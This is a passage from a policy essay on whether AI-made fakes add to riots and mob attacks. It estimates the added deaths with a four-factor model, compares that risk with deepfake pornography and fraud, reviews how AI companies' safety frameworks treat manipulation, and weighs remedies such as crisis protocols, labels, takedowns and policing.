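Fakes can also lead people to disbelieve genuine recordings. On 21 October 2026 Macron said that AI images had shown "scenes that never actually happened in France". ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) notes that he did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false. Such images did exist, but the looting was real, and so was much of the footage.

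A general accusation of fakery can discredit both genuine and fabricated footage. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that officials who call a clip fake should name it, publish a method that others can repeat, and correct their mistakes. The newsletter calls the danger the "liar's dividend", Chesney and Citron's term for the advantage that convincing fakes give to people who want to deny genuine evidence. It does not identify a real clip that Macron dismissed, so the case shows how the problem could arise, but not that it did.

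In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno report experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was video. Video may become less resistant to this tactic as more people learn how easily software can invent a recording.

Public doubt about real footage could either reduce or increase violence. If people doubted a genuine video of a police killing, fewer of them might riot, though the police might also escape punishment. Doubt could also make violence worse, because officials often need the public to trust real evidence to calm a crowd. Footage showing that a missing child is safe would achieve little if parents assumed the authorities had made it with AI. The European Union's labelling rules, which came into force in August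 2026, require makers to mark synthetic content, but they do not solve this problem because an unmarked video may be genuine or may come from someone who ignored the rules.

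## How much priority the risk deserves

Police forces, regulators and AI companies can't give every harm from synthetic media equal attention. Whether they should prioritize riots and mob attacks depends on how much violence AI adds and how that compares with harms such as fraud.

### An estimate in four factors

A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

added deaths per year = D × S × PN × A

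D is the number of people who die in riots and mob attacks each year, and S is the share of those deaths that follow a false story. PN is the probability of necessity, here the chance that a death after a false story would not have happened without it. A is the share of deaths caused by false stories that also depended on AI, meaning they would not have happened if the same story had been told in text or with recycled footage. In Southport the accusation spread as text, so A would be close to zero there even if the false story caused the riot.

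The values below are illustrative.

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, deaths a year | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| S, share after a false story | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| PN, probability of necessity | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| A, share that depended on AI | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Added deaths a year | 0.2 | 300 | 1,500 |

The range for A is loosely based on two measures of AI's share of false content. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-made, but AI content appeared in 24% of Full Fact's checks. If those figures are typical of the stories that precede violence, A should be lower than either, because some AI fakes replace text or old footage that would have worked just as well.

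The estimate depends most on A, which measures what AI adds to a false story. Raising A alone from 1% to 20% increases the low estimate from 0.2 to 4 deaths a year, while raising D or PN alone increases it only to 1. Better evidence on A would therefore narrow the estimate more than a better count of riots.

The high figure looks too high for the present. Suppose the 300 deaths came from 30 events a year, and investigators could prove AI's part in one event out of ten. There would then be three proven cases a year on average, and the chance of a year with none would be about 5%. Investigators have not proven AI's part in any of the recent cases in Indonesia, Romania, India and France. But if they could prove it in only one event out of 100, which is plausible for fakes that circulate in village messaging groups, the chance of a year with no proven cases would be 74%.

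Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer, because mob attacks and riots differ. Suppose 100 people die after false stories, 80 in riots and 20 in mob attacks. The stories were necessary for 10% of the riot deaths and 90% of the mob deaths, a total of 26 deaths. Suppose also that AI was essential to 2% of the stories behind those riot deaths and 30% of those behind the mob deaths. AI then added about 5.6 deaths. Averaging each percentage over all 100 deaths and multiplying the averages would give only about 2. Mob attacks therefore deserve a separate estimate, since a false accusation matters most there and AI can tailor one to a particular person.

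### Harms with victims who can be counted

The main argument for putting other harms first is that they already have many identifiable victims. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Another study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and 15% of British adults report having seen deepfake pornographic images.

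The 2.2% could be too high if some respondents answered carelessly, and it does not measure how many people become victims each year. But even a quarter of that rate would mean more than 250,000 victims in a country of 50 million adults.

Fraud is harder to measure because victims are often too embarrassed to report it, and there are no reliable totals. Documented cases include executives who transferred millions to impostors and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In one study, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time, so the technology is good enough for this kind of fraud.

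These harms also take fewer steps than a riot. A sexual image harms its subject when someone makes and shares it, even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. A fraudster has to fool one person with access to money, and can easily try again after each failure. Someone who wants a fake to start a riot also needs a willing crowd in one place and police who don't stop it.

Comparing these harms requires judging how bad each one is. Suppose sexual deepfakes have a million new victims worldwide each year. The high estimate of 300 deaths would then mean one added death for every 3,300 victims, and a reasonable person might think the two harms comparable. The low estimate would mean one added death for every five million victims, and the deepfakes would clearly matter more.

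Lawmakers have acted more firmly against sexual images than against other fakes. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the EU has banned AI systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with a grace period until 2 December 2026. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, includes a duty to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, according to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap*. A tool made for one abusive purpose is easier to ban than a general image generator that someone might use to accuse a neighbour of a crime.

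### The case for preparing for a rare disaster

People who give riots a higher priority can reply that an average hides the worst outcome. Suppose that each year AI fakes have a 99% chance of adding one death and a 1% chance of adding 10,000. The average is about 101 deaths a year, but any given decade has about a 90% chance of passing without the disaster. Convincing synthetic media have existed for less than a decade, so the absence of such a disaster so far is weak evidence against this possibility.

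Fakes are becoming cheaper and more realistic, so past rates may understate future ones. Violence between groups can also escalate through revenge. If each attack provokes r further attacks on average, and r is below 1, one attack leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) attacks in total, including the first. That is two attacks when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. An estimate that counts only the attack immediately after the fake would miss most of the harm in a place tense enough for r to reach 0.9.

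However, the largest massacres have depended heavily on organisers and governments. In Rwanda, where the government led the killing, about nine in ten participants would have joined without the radio station RTLM. A single fake may be less necessary for a massacre than for a small mob attack. The priority given to a disaster that kills 10,000 people also depends on its probability, which nobody can measure. Such a disaster would add an average of 100 deaths a year if it happened once in 100 years, but one if it happened once in 10,000 years. Fraud could also cause a rare disaster, such as a run on a large bank set off by a fake.

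This argument is a good reason for cheap preparations that would help in any large outbreak of violence, whatever started it, but a weaker reason to move investigators away from fraud and sexual images, where their work helps people every year. Preparing for crises also needs different arrangements from investigating these harms. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, left fraud and child sexual abuse out of its new rules for crises because they are persistent harms that need routine, long-term action.

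### Manipulation in AI safety frameworks

AI safety documents mostly cover this danger under manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses criminal use of fake content and manipulation alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, without ranking them. Its chapter on fake content concentrates on harm to individuals. The report describes real-world AI manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

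OpenAI decided in April 2025 to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, its process for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Riots that follow fakes meet some of these criteria, since deaths are irreversible. But AI's contribution has proved hard to measure, and rumours and recycled footage preceded riots long before AI could make fakes. OpenAI deals with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

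OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework covers all four but defines levels of capability for every risk except manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

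OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. Of the riots in Kosovo, Mandalay and Muzaffarnagar, only those in Muzaffarnagar killed more than 50 people, and the false video there was at most one of several causes. Most riots and mob attacks would fall below the 50-death threshold even if a model had made the fake.

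OpenAI's position could change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company is revising its Preparedness Framework because its Astra model came close to a critical level of cyber capability. That reason is unrelated to persuasion, so the revision may not change how the framework treats manipulation.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for manipulation, its term for a threshold at which a model could pose a severe risk. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, v3.1, dated 17 April 2026, lists manipulation as a form of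 misuse alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

Google DeepMind (2026), however, also calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory". To test for manipulation, its researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to AI steering or to a comparison without AI, then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. This is a sensible test of how far a model can influence one person, but it is of little use for judging the risk of riots. An image generator that never tries to persuade anyone could still make a fake picture of a shopkeeper with a kidnapped child, and whether a riot follows depends on who shares the picture and whether a crowd gathers.

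### Which remedies work if the story only coordinates

Remedies for this kind of violence target different steps between a fake and an attack. Some work only if people attack because they believe the story, so they would do little if it only tells people already willing to attack when and where to meet.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Does it help if the story only coordinates? |
|---|---|---|
| Quick official disclosure | Belief | A little, by keeping hesitant people at home |
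| Labels on AI content | Belief | Hardly at all |
| Fast removal of posts | Exposure and gathering | Yes, if it comes before the crowd has agreed to meet |
| Platform crisis procedures | Exposure and gathering | Yes, if they cover calls to gather |
| Policing | The gathering and the attack | Yes |
| Work on grievances | Willingness to take part | Yes, but slowly |

When police disclose facts about a suspect, people have less room to guess who committed the crime. In Southport, an early police statement about the suspect's religion might have made the mosque a less likely target. Thorough corrections modestly lowered approval of mob attacks in India and Pakistan, so some people in Southport would probably have listened to such a statement.

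But the truth does not always calm people. In Dublin the attacker really was born abroad, and confirming this would have helped the people calling for a riot. If the police disclosed a suspect's background only when it was likely to calm people, the public would soon take silence to mean that the suspect was foreign. A rule that the police release the same facts at the same stage of every serious case would prevent this. They would sometimes release a fact that rioters could use, so they would need officers ready on those days.

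### Crisis rules, labels and takedowns

Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) recommends that many online services prepare for events like the 2024 riots. It defines a crisis as an exceptional event that seriously endangers the British public and is closely linked to a surge of illegal content or content harmful to children. Each service should choose indicators for detecting a crisis, such as police information or a rise in complaints, and have a team of senior staff ready to respond. Large services should also open a direct channel to the police. The service should record what worked once the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

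Ofcom rejected calls to cover misinformation that is neither illegal nor harmful to children, because the Online Safety Act does not give it that power. Its measures could therefore miss a post giving a false name for a murder suspect but cover one telling people to burn a particular hotel. If false stories mainly help people coordinate violence, this gap matters less, because the calls to gather and attack are more important than the false name.

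The measures have other limits. Each service decides for itself whether a crisis is under way, and in Southport a Telegram group was calling a protest only six hours after the murders. Ofcom's case for the measures rests mostly on reasoning and existing industry practice, not on measured reductions in violence. The UK government says Ofcom hurried the measures through because ministers, MPs and others were strongly interested in the part online activity plays in offline violence. When Ofcom published the measures in June 2026, they still had to go through Parliament before taking effect.

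Since 20 February 2026, platforms in India have had three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful content after receiving a notice, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) explains that the shorter deadlines apply to all content, not just AI-made posts. They can therefore also cover recycled footage. The rules also require labels and information about the origin of AI-made material, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

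Removal within three hours may be fast enough for a post that advertises a protest for the next evening, as in Southport, but it is too slow for an attack like the one in Rainpada, where the crowd formed soon after the men got off a bus. The three hours also begin only when the platform receives a notice, and a post in a village messaging group may never prompt one. The rules were in force when protesters and police clashed in Ujjain in September 2026, though we can't tell from one case how many other clashes they prevented. Fast removal on official orders could also suppress true reports, including reports of police violence.

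The EU relies more on transparency. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose it. The same duty covers AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. Companies that provide AI systems must add marks that software can detect. This marking duty applies to systems already on the market from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). A separate law postponed other parts of the AI Act, but these duties still applied from August, according to the law firm Cobalt. Companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

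Warning labels have a modest effect on belief. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they raised viewers' accuracy at spotting AI-made videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so the share who missed the fake fell by about an eighth, from 89% to 78%. AI labels do nothing about recycled footage, and people who make a fake to start an attack are unlikely to label it. A label also wouldn't stop someone who knows that a picture is false but expects a crowd to gather anyway.

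### Policing and grievances

Police can stop a crowd without knowing whether the story behind it is true, so policing helps whatever role the story plays in the violence. It also applies to all the violence in the estimate, a large part of which no false story caused. If police prevented 1% of all deaths in riots and mob attacks, they would save 10 lives a year with the low values and 50 with the high ones. If labels cut deaths from AI fakes by an eighth, a generous assumption, they would save about one life every 40 years with the low values and 37 a year with the high ones.

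With the high values, removing every AI fake would save 300 lives a year, more than this would, but no available measure can remove them all. The comparison also ignores costs and side effects. Officers who act on a false alarm can start a fight themselves, as may have happened in Baltimore in 2015, and some governments don't want their police to stop a riot. Labels may still be worth having because they could also help against fraud.

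Reducing grievances and hostility makes every trigger less dangerous, whether true or false. VK and Nazi radio both had more effect where hostility was already strong, so reducing it should also weaken the effect of future fakes. But a method that works on a large scale is hard to find.

Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, tested whether adverts could reduce online hate in Nigeria. They identified 73,136 X users who had engaged with hateful posts about Nigerian ethnic groups, and randomly chose about half to target with adverts carrying a 42-second friendly message from Nigerian celebrities. The adverts reached 46% of the targeted users over 140 days. Hateful posts fell by 2.5% across the whole targeted group, which implies a fall of about 5.5% among those who received an advert. After a short gap, about three quarters of the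 effect remained over the next four months.

The chosen users also posted 4.6% less overall, so they may have used X less without becoming less hostile. The fall was clear only among people who had posted a smaller share of hate to begin with. That fits the evidence from corrections, which also suggests that committed people are the hardest to influence.

Jahani and colleagues also looked at 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts the participants often shared. For each extra percentage point of an account's audience that the campaign targeted, participants shared about 2.9% fewer of that account's hateful posts. Other people also appeared to share fewer, but that could be due to chance. Applying these effects to the whole campaign suggests that sharing of the accounts' hateful posts fell by about half, but this estimate is extrapolated from small differences.

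The Nigerian experiment measured posts rather than attacks, and a riot needs only a few hundred people, who may be the ones the videos did not influence. The advantage of a video campaign is that it can work without anyone identifying a fake or removing it within three hours. If the Nigerian result holds elsewhere, a campaign could run before an election or a contested anniversary, when organisers are most likely to look for an incident to use.
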